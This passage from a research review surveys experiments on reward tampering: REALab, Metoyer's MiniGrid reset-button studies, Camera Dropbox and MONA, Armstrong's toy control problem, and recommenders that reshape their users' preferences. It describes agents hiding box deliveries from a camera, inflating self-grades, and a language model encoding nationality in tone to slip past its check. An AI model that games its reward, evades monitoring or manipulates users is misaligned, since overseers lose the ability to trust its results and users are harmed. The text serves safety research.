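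The tuning does not undermine the comparison between algorithms in Unlock Door, because all of them faced the same opportunity. But as with the 2017 gridworlds, the tampering rate is a poor guide to how often tampering would arise in a world that nobody had set up to elicit it. REALab also provides a negative result. Reinforcement learning led to tampering in most episodes when the blocks were close enough, but when they were too far away, the agents missed a reward that they could have collected with the same simple movement.

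This also makes a test that shows no tampering hard to interpret. The developer might have an algorithm that does not reinforce tampering, or a standard algorithm whose agent has not yet found the opportunity. The standard algorithm would become a problem if someone moved the blocks closer, trained the agent for longer or gave it a better way to explore.

### What makes an accident likely

Kumar and colleagues list several factors that affect the chance of accidental tampering, including how much a single action can do. The avatar in REALab has to approach a block and push it, while a software assistant that keeps its users' ratings in a file could overwrite them all with one command. Powerful actions shorten the sequence that the learner has to find by chance. In the four-action example, each extra step made discovery 40 times rarer.

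How closely the feedback is tied to the task also matters. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and might come to change the user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Such an assistant can't do its job without affecting the person who rates it, so it constantly has opportunities to tamper. The apples in REALab have no such connection with the blocks, and distance alone was enough to keep agents from discovering the blocks.

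The security of the mechanism also matters, but protecting it against accidents differs from protecting it against deliberate tampering. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the example of a program that makes its user type a confirmation before deleting a project. The confirmation prevents mistakes but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the project, whereas a secret password helps with both. Even a six-letter word is strong protection against a learner that types letters at random, since its chance of typing the word in one attempt is about 1 in 309 million. A language model might type it on the first attempt because it has seen many such confirmations.

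REALab's registers had no comparable protection. Uesato and colleagues noticed this when they trained agents to imitate a demonstrator and used the blocks to convey the demonstrator's actions. Random moves often shifted the reading for a whole episode, so the agents received the wrong actions to copy. One imitation method lost about half its return and another about three quarters. The same constant shift does little harm to an agent that learns from approval, because it doesn't change the differences in approval between actions.

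The last factor is the size and duration of the effect. A large effect stands out from the ordinary variation in reward, and a lasting one gives the learner many high rewards after a single accident. Moving the base block has a large and lasting effect, while a nudge to the offset block changes only one reading, which a learner could easily miss among the others. The myopic agents, however, gain no more from a lasting effect than from a brief one of the same size.

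### Later tests of the same idea

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues called REALab their internal platform when they shared drafts of the two papers on the forum LessWrong. Later researchers have mostly examined the ideas behind decoupled approval in their own settings.

Shah objected that, because the agent learns by trial and error, decoupling begins to help only after the agent has tampered by chance. REALab puts the blocks back each episode, so the agent can make the mistake many times and still learn the right policy. But if the first accident rewrote the reward function's code, training could not undo the damage by failing to reinforce the act. Shah thought the method better suited to cases where each act of tampering does little harm and only a long series would be serious.

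Farquhar, Carey and Everitt identify a similar limit in theory. They propose training an agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through a part of the world it should leave alone, such as a user's preferences. They treat decoupled approval as a special case of this method. An agent trained this way has no incentive to influence that part of the world, but it may still do so as a side effect. The method is safe only if that part is "stable", meaning actions not meant to influence it are unlikely to harm it. They say earlier work relied on this condition without acknowledging it. The blocks in Unlock Door meet the condition only partly, because an agent with no reason to touch them still disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

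The approval can also be open to influence. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine myopic training with approval from an overseer. They also tested the method in a gridworld where the agent can block a camera. They consider decoupled approval similar to their method but reliant on stronger assumptions. In one experiment, they tested a conceptually related scheme on a language model that handled loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it. In the training data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision.

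For the rewriting step, the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy's decisions changed with it. This finding does not contradict the REALab results, because the approval there came from a network that rated the queried action without trying it out. If a supervisor rates an action by its outcome, the agent may learn to produce outcomes that look good, and asking about a separate action does not prevent this.

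Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler separation between an agent and its reward. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, while in another the models still graded themselves but an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward. The tasks were sorting film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles.

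This arrangement avoids the distance problem because every attempt includes a grade. A model can find the benefit of a high grade as soon as its grades vary. When the grades set the reward, they exceeded measured accuracy on the summaries by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they did not, they still exceeded it by about 0.55, which Africa and Ting attribute to overconfidence that the models had anyway. One model kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, much as the approval agent in REALab threw a register and went back to collecting apples.

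The calculation for decoupled approval also explains why training did not reinforce high grades in the second condition. Once the model has written its answer, its grade doesn't affect the outside reward, so the average update to the grade is zero. For the same reason, training doesn't correct a habit that the model had before training. Decoupled approval could in principle correct such a habit, because the agent would sometimes ask about the tampering action and receive a low score. In Unlock Door, however, the approval ignored tampering, so a push scored badly only if it took the agent away from the apples.

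## A button that resets the agent's needs: the MiniGrid experiments of 2026

In REALab, agents failed to discover tampering when the blocks were too far away. Metoyer tested the opposite situation, in which an agent can tamper at any moment with a single action. The experiments use two small worlds from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid environments, and add a reward modelled on hunger and thirst. This added reward has a fixed limit per episode, and an agent that does its task well collects most of it anyway, so tampering gains it very little. But when Metoyer gave agents a button that triggered the reward directly, almost none learned the task.

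### Reward as relief from needs

In the main world, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal in the next room within 640 steps. It sees only a 7 × 7 patch of the grid. The task reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal at step $t$, when it receives $1 - 0.9t/640$. With this sparse reward alone, PPO learned DoorKey in 8 of 10 runs in *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) and in 11 of 20 runs by Metoyer.

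To help the learner, Metoyer added a "satiation" reward based on three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount $g$ at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A view the agent has not yet had in that episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object removes the need to grasp, and opening or closing a door removes the need to open. The drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the satiation reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

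$$D_t = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

For example, if the needs do not grow, picking up the key for the first time lowers the need to grasp from 0.5 to 0 and gives a reward of 0.25. The first new view lowers the need to explore from 0.5 to 0.4 and gives a reward of 0.09. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing relieves them, the first step gives a reward of about −0.019.

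The idea comes from Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define an animal's drive as the distance between its bodily state and an ideal state, and its reward as any reduction in that distance. They compare this to a walk over a hill whose height is the drive, where going down is rewarding and going up is punishing. If all steps count equally, the total reward depends only on the starting and ending heights, because climbs cancel equal descents.

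This gives the satiation reward its limit. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the sum

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T)$$

reduces to $D_0 - D_T$. The starting drive is $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and the final drive cannot be negative, so the total cannot exceed 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise the limit. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total is the starting drive minus a weighted average of the drives after each step:

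$$G = D_0 - \big(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2 + \dots + w_T D_T\big)$$

The last weight $w_T$ is $\gamma^{T-1}$, and every earlier weight $w_t$ is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. The weights add up to 1 and no drive is negative, so the total is still at most 0.75. An agent gets close to that limit only if its needs fall early and stay low.

### What a press is worth

One of the seven actions available to MiniGrid agents, "done", has no effect in these tasks except in the runs with the button, where it sets all three needs to zero. Metoyer classifies this as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input. The button works anywhere in the grid, like the channel-changing action in the television experiment, but the total reward from changing channels had no limit.

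Pressing the button on the first step gives a reward of 0.75, which is the full limit. Later presses only return the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew. At a growth rate of 1/160, each need rises to 0.0375 in the six steps after a press. The agent loses 0.0042 in satiation reward over those steps, and another press returns exactly that amount. The agent's total stays within the limit however often it presses, because zero is an ordinary value for a need.

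The result might differ if the reward function depended on something other than the needs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that sent the same amount directly to the stomach. They suggest that the brain estimates the reward from taste and smell, before the body's need falls. On that account, pressing a button that changed only the need would bring no reward, and saccharine is rewarding because its taste suggests nutrients that it does not contain.

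With Metoyer's reward function, an agent that fails the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. An agent that solves it quickly gets nearly 1 for reaching the goal and also collects much of the satiation reward, because the key and the door relieve two of its needs. After the experiments, Metoyer confirmed this on 200 DoorKey layouts by finding the shortest solution to each (typically 17 steps) and adding one or two button presses. The lowest discounted return on any layout was 1.46.

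Metoyer also calculated the best policy exactly, without exploration, for a simplified 7 × 5 grid. At a growth rate of 1/160, the best policy presses the button once, at the start, and reaches the goal in 12 steps. At 1/40, it presses twice and takes 13 steps. The button adds only 0.012 to the return at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one, because the key and the door would soon have relieved the same needs.

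Africa and Ting set out formal conditions under which controlling the reward channel always beats working on the task. In DoorKey, the best policy is to press the button and also work on the task, and an agent that only presses the button is far from optimal.

### Two successes in eighty

Metoyer trained PPO for 2 million steps per run, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 random seeds per setting. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

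The settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO used advantage normalisation. An action's advantage is how much better its outcome was than expected, and PPO reinforces actions in proportion to it. Normalisation rescales the advantages within each small batch of experience so that their typical size is the same in every batch.

The last two columns give the median share of steps on which the agents took the "done" action late in training. In the runs without the button, the action did nothing.

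| Growth rate, normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button | "Done" without button | "Done" with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| 1/160, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| 1/40, on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| 1/40, off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.9% | 18.9% |

In total, PPO solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In the second world, KeyCorridor, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. PPO solved this task in all 20 runs without the button and in none of 20 with it. Metoyer had expected about 6 successes.

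The button also made the satiation reward worse than having none. With normalisation on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs using the task reward alone. With the satiation reward, it solved DoorKey in all 20 runs at the slower growth rate, but with both the satiation reward and the button, it did so in only one.

Nine runs without the button failed, all at a growth rate of 1/40 with normalisation on. The agents learned to pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again. This is reward gaming, since the reward process worked as written, but it lost the agents reward because the other two needs climbed while they kept the need to grasp low. In earlier runs at a growth rate of 1/20, agents with this habit averaged a discounted return of −0.94, far less than they would have earned by solving the task. PPO can therefore settle into a repetitive habit even when other behaviour would earn more reward,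 though this habit depended on the setting. It never appeared in DoorKey with normalisation off, and in KeyCorridor it faded during training.

### Whether the agents learned to press

It is unclear whether the agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* found the button and came to prefer it to their task, as the title suggests. Metoyer had planned to call any agent that pressed the button at least once per episode a tamperer, and all 80 DoorKey agents with the button met that standard. But failed episodes lasted over 600 steps, and an agent that picks its actions at random presses the button on 14.3% of steps, or about 91 times in 640. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed it less often than that.

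Their behaviour also stayed close to random. The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With seven actions, it ranges from 0, if the agent always takes the same action in a given situation, to 1.95, if all seven are equally likely. The median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings with the button, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

Metoyer's "safer summary" is therefore that PPO failed to learn the task, its policy stayed diffuse, and its rate of pressing the button adjusted to how fast the needs grew. Metoyer considers this safer than saying that PPO learned to tamper.

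At a growth rate of 1/160, the agents could gain little by learning to press, because a rough calculation puts the reward of an agent acting at random at over 90% of the maximum. If only the button relieves its needs, a random agent takes six other actions on average before its first press, and its discounted satiation reward comes to about 0.69. When Metoyer replayed the agents trained for two million steps, they collected about 0.69 with normalisation on and 0.71 with it off.

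At a growth rate of 1/40, the same calculation gives about 0.55 for a random agent, or somewhat more if new views also relieve its needs. The trained agents collected 0.72 and 0.70 and pressed the button more often than chance, so training did reinforce tampering at this rate. With normalisation on, training also reinforced tampering at the slower rate of 1/160, but only early on. After 200,000 steps, the median share of presses was 25% at 1/160 and 71% at 1/40, and it later fell to 6% and 27%.

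The fall may occur because repeated presses quickly lose their value. Once the needs are near zero, another press gains the agent almost nothing, and no other action gains it much either. PPO also receives a small bonus for varied behaviour, which has more influence when the actions are nearly equal in value. Metoyer did not vary this bonus, but names it as the setting most likely to affect the result.

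Whether these agents count as having learned to tamper depends on the setting. At the faster growth rate, reinforcement made them press the button more often than chance. At the slower rate, they ended up pressing it less often than chance, and they could collect most of the reward from tampering without learning anything. The agents didn't learn the task in either setting.

### Why the task was lost

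One possible explanation is that the button shrinks the intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. Without the button, the key and the door each give a reward of 0.25. Metoyer found that these one-time rewards were probably what made the satiation reward useful, because agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast as the others. But if an agent presses the button six steps before it picks up the key, its need to grasp is only 0.0375 when it reaches the key (at a growth rate of 1/160), and the key gives a reward of about 0.0014.

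This explanation must be partly right, but it is incomplete. In KeyCorridor, PPO learned the task in all 20 runs with no satiation reward, so it did not need stepping stones there. Yet it failed in every run with the button, so the button must also have interfered with learning from the task reward.

Metoyer's explanation is that the frequent rewards from pressing drowned out the rare reward from the goal. PPO collected 2,048 steps of experience between updates, enough for about three 640-step episodes, and the first press in each episode is worth up to about 0.75. At that rate, an agent that reaches the goal in 2% of its episodes does so about once every 16 updates. It may also earn little for it, since a success at step 600 gives a task reward of just 0.16. Normalisation could make matters worse, because the rewards from pressing would then set the scale for the occasional success.

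Metoyer did not test this explanation, and the existing runs cannot show what role normalisation played. The learner also failed with normalisation off, but in that setting PPO failed to learn DoorKey from the task reward alone in all 20 runs.

A failed prediction gives some support to the idea that the signal from the goal was drowned out. Metoyer had expected a good number of agents to partly learn to reach the goal and then lose the skill as they pressed the button more. Of the 80 agents with the button, 79 reached the goal at least once, and the median first success came after 27,344 steps, very early in training. Two of the 79 went on to solve the task. Of the 77 that did not, only 7 had ever succeeded in a tenth of their recent episodes and then declined to half their peak or less, whereas Metoyer had predicted at least 16. In six of those seven, pressing rose clearly above a random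 agent's rate before success declined, as one would expect if tampering displaced the task. Most of the other 70 reached the goal only by chance and never learned to reach it reliably.

Metoyer published this prediction and the study's other 22 hypotheses with their outcomes, including 9 failures, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. From the third round of experiments on, Metoyer also recorded a digital fingerprint of each prediction file before training began. Readers can check that a file matches its fingerprint, but no outside service recorded when Metoyer made the fingerprint, so they have only the author's word for the dates. The study has a single author and used one learning algorithm with nearly the same settings throughout.

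Metoyer regards the lock-in that Çağatan and Zhao found in language models as the closest earlier result, but says it differs because the shortcut in their absent-supervisor world also earned more of the reward that training maximised. That is true only while the supervisor is away, since habitually taking the shortcut reduced the models' observed reward over all episodes. In both experiments, then, training failed to find the policy with the highest observed reward. But the language models settled on one route, while Metoyer's agents kept acting almost at random.

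The result also limits what designers can infer from a proof about the best policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found something similar in the same world when they added exploration bonuses to PPO, with a correction that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Over short training runs, the agents still behaved differently from agents without a bonus. A reward with a firm limit removes the incentive to abandon the task, but an agent can still fail to learn it.

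### A price on each press

Metoyer then penalised the agents for pressing the button by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward each time. These runs used DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on, again with 20 seeds for each penalty. They are the most direct measurement so far of how a penalty limits tampering, because only the size of the penalty changed between conditions. The last column gives the average success rate over all of training, which is higher if the agents learn sooner.

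| Cost per press | Solved | Median share of steps pressing | Median episode length | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps | 82% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | not given | 90% |

Learning recovered abruptly when the penalty for a press rose from 0.01 to 0.1. Metoyer had calculated beforehand that in the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, which is close, as expected, to the 0.012 that the button adds to the return there. This threshold lies between the two tested penalties, but they differ by a factor of ten and Metoyer tested none in between. The calculation also left out the need to explore, which a press relieves too, so the threshold for the full task may be higher.

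Even an exact match would not show that the threshold explains the recovery. Below the threshold, the best policy is to press the button once at the start and then solve the task. The agents penalized 0.01 for pressing instead pressed about once every 23 steps throughout long episodes, and most of them never learned to reach the goal.

A simpler explanation is the penalty for pressing at random. An untrained agent that presses 91 times in a full-length episode loses 0.91 at a penalty of 0.01 per press, only a little more than the most it can gain in satiation reward. At a penalty of 0.1 it loses 9.1, far more than it could gain from relief and the goal together. The quickest way for it to increase its reward is then to stop pressing. Once it has stopped, the key and the door give their full rewards again and can guide it to the goal. This explanation also puts the change between 0.01 and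 0.1, so the results are consistent with both it and the calculated threshold.

The penalty for pressing the button was more effective than Metoyer expected. Metoyer predicted that with a penalty of 0.1, 17 of the 20 agents would still press at least once per episode and only 3 would solve the task. In the experiment, 7 still pressed that often and all 20 solved it. A first press still brought a short-term gain, since its reward of up to about 0.75 could far exceed the penalty. But an agent on its way to the key and the door would soon have collected most of that reward without pressing.

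In DoorKey, a penalty for pressing the button helped by reducing the number of presses during training, so that the agent could learn from the rewards for the key, the door and the goal. Under the simple condition for when tampering is worthwhile, a penalty works by making tampering worth less than the task, but here tampering without doing the task was already worth less when there was no penalty. The reduction in presses took some time, and with a penalty of 0.1 the agents solved the task in every run but learned more slowly than agents without a button.

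Like the penalty for covering dirt in Osei's cleaning robot, the penalty for pressing the button works only if the designer can detect every act of tampering. This is trivial in MiniGrid, because pressing the button is one of seven known actions. A designer who knows that much about a real system could often remove the means of tampering instead.

### A reward found by search

Metoyer had designed the satiation reward by hand, so an unlucky design might have caused the collapse. A second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used an automated search to choose the reward. Each candidate was based on four needs, which the agent could relieve by getting a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. The search could adjust how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back, for twelve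 numbers in all.

One search method drew 120 candidates at random. The other, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, also tried 120, but concentrated on the region where earlier candidates had done well. Metoyer scored each candidate by training PPO with it on DoorKey and a related task, UnlockPickup, and measuring the average success rate over training. Metoyer then rescored the best candidates from each method with new random seeds. The whole search took 1,560 training runs, none of which included a reset button.

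With the reward that Metoyer selected from CMA-ES, PPO solved DoorKey in all 20 runs without the button, and its average success over training was 0.829. With the button, the average fell to 0.136 and PPO solved the task in only 4 runs. PPO with the task reward alone had averaged 0.286, although with different random seeds, so the button again seems to have made the added reward worse than none.

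Again, the agents stayed fairly close to random. Late in training they pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for a random agent. They collected an average satiation reward of 0.637 per episode, out of a possible 0.640. Agents without the button collected 0.592 while learning to do the task, so the button added 0.045 per episode.

The selected reward also makes the loss of stepping stones easier to see. Its needs for picking up, dropping and opening never grow back, so only the first event of each kind in an episode earns a reward. If an agent presses the button before it reaches the key, it gets no satiation reward from the key or the door for the rest of the episode. A random agent presses the button within its first few steps, usually long before it reaches the key. But this doesn't explain why the agents did worse than they did with the task reward alone, if that difference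 is real.

The second study is more reliable in two respects. Metoyer committed the plan, including the button test, to a public repository on 28 October 2026, before any search results existed, so its timing doesn't depend on the author's word. Metoyer also corrected the first study's event detection. During training, it had missed every door event in the first episode of each of the 16 parallel worlds, and pick-ups and door events on the last step of every episode. The collapse reappeared with the corrected program, although the reward function had also changed. Both studies are by the same author and use the same kind of learner, so the second is not an independent replication.

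The search could not have selected a reward that withstands the button, because no candidate was tested in a world with one. Metoyer recommends that designers who search for rewards include the exploits they can foresee in the worlds where they test candidates. Rewards in this family could easily fail such a test. If every need counts positively, as in the selected reward, pressing the button gives a reward equal to the whole current drive. An agent that acts at random first presses it within a few steps, usually while most of the starting drive remains.

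## Blocking a camera: tampering that takes several steps

Metoyer's agents could tamper by pressing a button once. In Camera Dropbox, a gridworld that Farquhar and colleagues built to test MONA, tampering takes a series of moves, and until the last one the agent is worse off than if it had worked honestly.

The grid has 4 × 4 cells, two boxes that the agent can push, and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want exactly one box in the hole. The observed reward is 1 for every box pushed into the hole, while the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. Every step carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A box left in the bottom row blocks the camera's view, so the agent can push the other box into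 the hole undetected and then push the blocking box in after it.

The camera stops the agent from earning more than the task is worth, so it is part of the reward process in the broad sense, even though it does not supply the reward. Blocking it is a form of input tampering.

### Counting the moves

The boxes always start in the four middle cells. Suppose the agent stands in the upper left of these cells, with one box directly below it and the other directly to its right, and can push only one box at a time. The honest route takes four moves, while tampering takes fourteen. On the honest route, the agent pushes the lower box down into the bottom row, walks round to the box's right side and pushes it into the hole, for a total of 0.96.

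| Moves | What the agent does | Total reward so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Walks to the cell above the right-hand box and pushes it down into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera | −0.04 |
| 5–8 | Pushes the other box to the left edge, walks round it and pushes it down into the hole | 0.92 |
| 9–14 | Walks round to the far side of the blocking box and pushes it into the hole | 1.86 |

The first seven moves earn nothing. The eighth earns a reward of 1, which an honest agent would have earned four moves earlier. After thirteen moves the total is 0.87, still below 0.96, and tampering becomes worthwhile only with the fourteenth.

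### Armstrong's toy problem

Farquhar and colleagues based Camera Dropbox on Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), in which a robot can push six blocks into a hole. Armstrong's robot can earn a reward of at most 1, however many blocks it delivers, and each block has a 0.99 probability of triggering that reward. A second block raises the chance of a reward from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the robot gains slightly by blocking the camera that would otherwise switch it off after the first.

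Armstrong explained how a robot with a model of the camera could plan this, and added that a Q-learning robot could learn it by trial and error without knowing anything about the camera. He offered no experiment. The claim about Q-learning is plausible in principle, but the tiny gain would make learning slow. A robot would need about 400 single-block deliveries to tell an average reward of 0.99 from 0.9999 with reasonable confidence. In Camera Dropbox the second box is worth a full point, so an agent can learn its value far more easily.

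One reader of Armstrong's post objected that somebody would presumably notice the robot's behaviour before it delivered all six blocks. This is a fair point about a robot that learns by trial and error, because it has to practise during training, when its designers can watch. A robot that plans may give no sign until it carries out the whole plan.

In another comment, someone proposed switching the robot off whenever anything blocks the camera's view. That would also stop honest deliveries along the bottom row, because the box blocks the view on its way to the hole.

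### What planning with known rules can show

Armstrong later programmed a simplified version, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* (2017). The program worked backwards to compute the best achievable reward from every position, and each round of computation let the robot look roughly one move further ahead. After 3 rounds, the robot crashed itself quickly to avoid further step penalties, and after 6 it delivered one box. It first blocked the camera after 17 rounds, and after 20 it had the most efficient plan for blocking the camera and delivering every box.

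Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of method, called value iteration, for most of their Camera Dropbox results. It repeats the update

$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\,\big]$$

for every state $s$. If the computation starts from zero and runs $M$ times, the resulting agent takes account of the next $M$ steps, so $M$ is its optimization horizon. With $M = 50$ the agent considers the whole episode.

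Value iteration updates every state, using the rules of the grid to work out where each action leads, so the agent never has to try anything. Q-learning has a very similar update but applies it only to steps the agent has taken. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent with a longer horizon "learns to block the camera's line of sight", although the agent in these experiments did no exploring. The results show that blocking the camera is optimal for observed reward if the agent looks far enough ahead, but they are not evidence that an exploring agent would discover it.

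They do show what a model adds. In the example layout, the update passes the value of the fourteenth move back to the first, although the agent has never made any of the moves and most of them are worthless on their own. An agent that looks only three moves ahead sees no reward from the starting position. With a horizon of four to eleven moves, it sees one delivery and makes it. With a horizon of twelve or more, it tampers. Twelve is enough because the agent plans again at every move, and the honest route also begins by pushing a box between the camera and the hole. After two honest moves, the agent is only twelve moves away from having delivered both boxes.

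Across many starting positions, Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that tampering became more common as the horizon grew. They also tested a version with four semi-transparent boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be without tampering. Larger grids, up to 7 × 7, lengthened both the honest and the tampering routes and did not change the overall pattern.

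However, a longer horizon does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Why a one-step agent leaves the camera alone

An agent with a horizon of one step and no other guidance would be useless in this grid unless a box happened to be next to the hole. MONA therefore adds approval, which Farquhar and colleagues computed as the value of the next state under a policy that delivers exactly one box.

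In the example layout, the first honest move leaves the agent three moves from a delivery, so that move's approval is 0.97. The first move of the tampering route in the table above leaves it five moves away, for an approval of 0.95. The one-step agent takes the honest move because its approval is higher, and the same is true at each later move. As with the myopic agents in REALab, a reward at the end of the tampering route does not influence the moves before it.

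Low-quality approval weakens this protection. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With noise almost as large as the reward for a box, the agent tampered more than one that received no approval.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent exploits that take a single step. In a coding task, for example, an agent could write a program that just lists the expected answers to the tests. Even in Camera Dropbox, the definitions imply that a one-step agent would take the second box if it were one push away from doing so and the first box had already been delivered unseen. The observed reward for that push is 1, which outweighs the approval for waiting.

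As in REALab, high-level actions weaken the protection that myopia gives. Armstrong described a variant in which the agent only chooses which block a simple robot should push. The agent can then obstruct the camera with two choices instead of a series of moves, by choosing a block that will pass in front of the camera and switching to another block halfway.

### What the neural network learned

The evidence about discovery is in the appendix. Farquhar and colleagues trained a small neural network with PPO, which has no access to the rules of the grid. They averaged results over 10 runs of ordinary PPO and 10 runs of PPO with MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from their released data and a training length of about a million steps.

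| Training | Tampered | Delivered one box as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If 91.5% is the average over the ten runs, every run must have ended with some tampering, because even if the agent tampered in every episode of nine runs, it would still have tampered in 15% of episodes in the tenth. In an earlier version of the experiment, the agent learned to tamper in only two of three runs.

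Heath writes that the agent reliably converges to tampering because it is rewarded, and does not stumble into it by accident. The reward explains why the agents kept tampering, but they had to tamper once before the reward could have any effect. An agent moving at random would make the example's fourteen moves in order about once in 268 million attempts. A million steps contain only 20,000 full-length episodes, or somewhat more if many end early.

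The agents probably succeeded because they did not have to find the whole sequence at once. Many different sequences work, and in five of the six possible arrangements of the boxes, at least one box starts just above the bottom row. The agents also learn most of the necessary skills from the honest task. Once an agent can deliver one box, it only has to leave the other in the camera's way, which can happen by accident. Its delivery then earns the usual reward of 1, but the episode continues, and the agent can deliver the remaining box the same way.

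The training settings also helped. The discount factor was 1, so the second box counted in full however late it came, and PPO received a bonus for varied behaviour. Even so, an agent that quickly settles on the honest route has few chances for such an accident. This may be why the agent in the earlier run never learned to tamper.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering tampering. They started PPO from a policy that always tampered and continued its training with MONA. Once training stopped reinforcing the moves that led to tampering, the agent unlearned it in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

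### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the tampering result with a model-free learner. Heath reran the value iteration but took the PPO percentages from the original data. Heath's own PPO runs mostly tested approval from learned classifiers and lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, or about 61 full-length episodes at most. None of the learned classifiers led to strong tampering, but the best of these runs delivered one box as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to tamper.

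An older experiment on Armstrong's version comes closer. In *DQN agent in toy control problem*, the blogger Gwern and a collaborator trained a Deep Q-Network on a 5 × 7 grid with six blocks. They lowered the chance of a reward per block from 0.99 to 0.8 because learning was much slower at the original value. They also gave a separate reward for each block, which made a second block worth much more than in Armstrong's problem. The exploration rate started at 1 and halved with every tenfold increase in the number of actions.

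The agent seemed to learn to deliver a block within 3,000 actions. By 30,000 actions it seemed to push a block into the bottom row first. This looks like an attempt to block the camera, because pushing that block takes at least four moves and earns nothing, while the robot could deliver the block directly below its starting position with three moves straight down. But Gwern found it hard to tell what the agent had learned and didn't count the episodes with more than one delivery.

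Camera Dropbox itself would allow a much clearer test. Its agent and two boxes can be arranged in fewer than 2,000 ways, so plain Q-learning could keep a separate value for every action in every arrangement. Researchers could then record when the agent first delivered a box unseen and how many more times it did so before it tampered regularly.

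## Simulated recommenders that change the users who reward them

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or songs to show each user. If its designers train it by reinforcement learning, its reward usually comes from clicks, so its users are part of the reward process. Showing someone an article can change what that person clicks on later. A recommender therefore acts on the source of its reward every time it makes a recommendation, whereas the agent in Camera Dropbox had to arrange boxes before it could tamper.

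### Five users and thirty articles

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender of political news. In each episode it recommends 30 articles, one at a time, to a single user. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns a reward of 1. The five simulated users start with these probabilities of clicking:

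| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Simulated partisan users become more partisan when they see articles from the opposing side. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They capped the click probabilities at 0.75, although their formal definition puts the cap at 1.

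The recommender is a Q-learning agent with a table of values and a discount factor of 0.999. For each source, it sees how many articles it has recommended and how many of those the user clicked. These six counts have about 1.9 million possible combinations. The agent does not see the user's click probabilities or political leaning.

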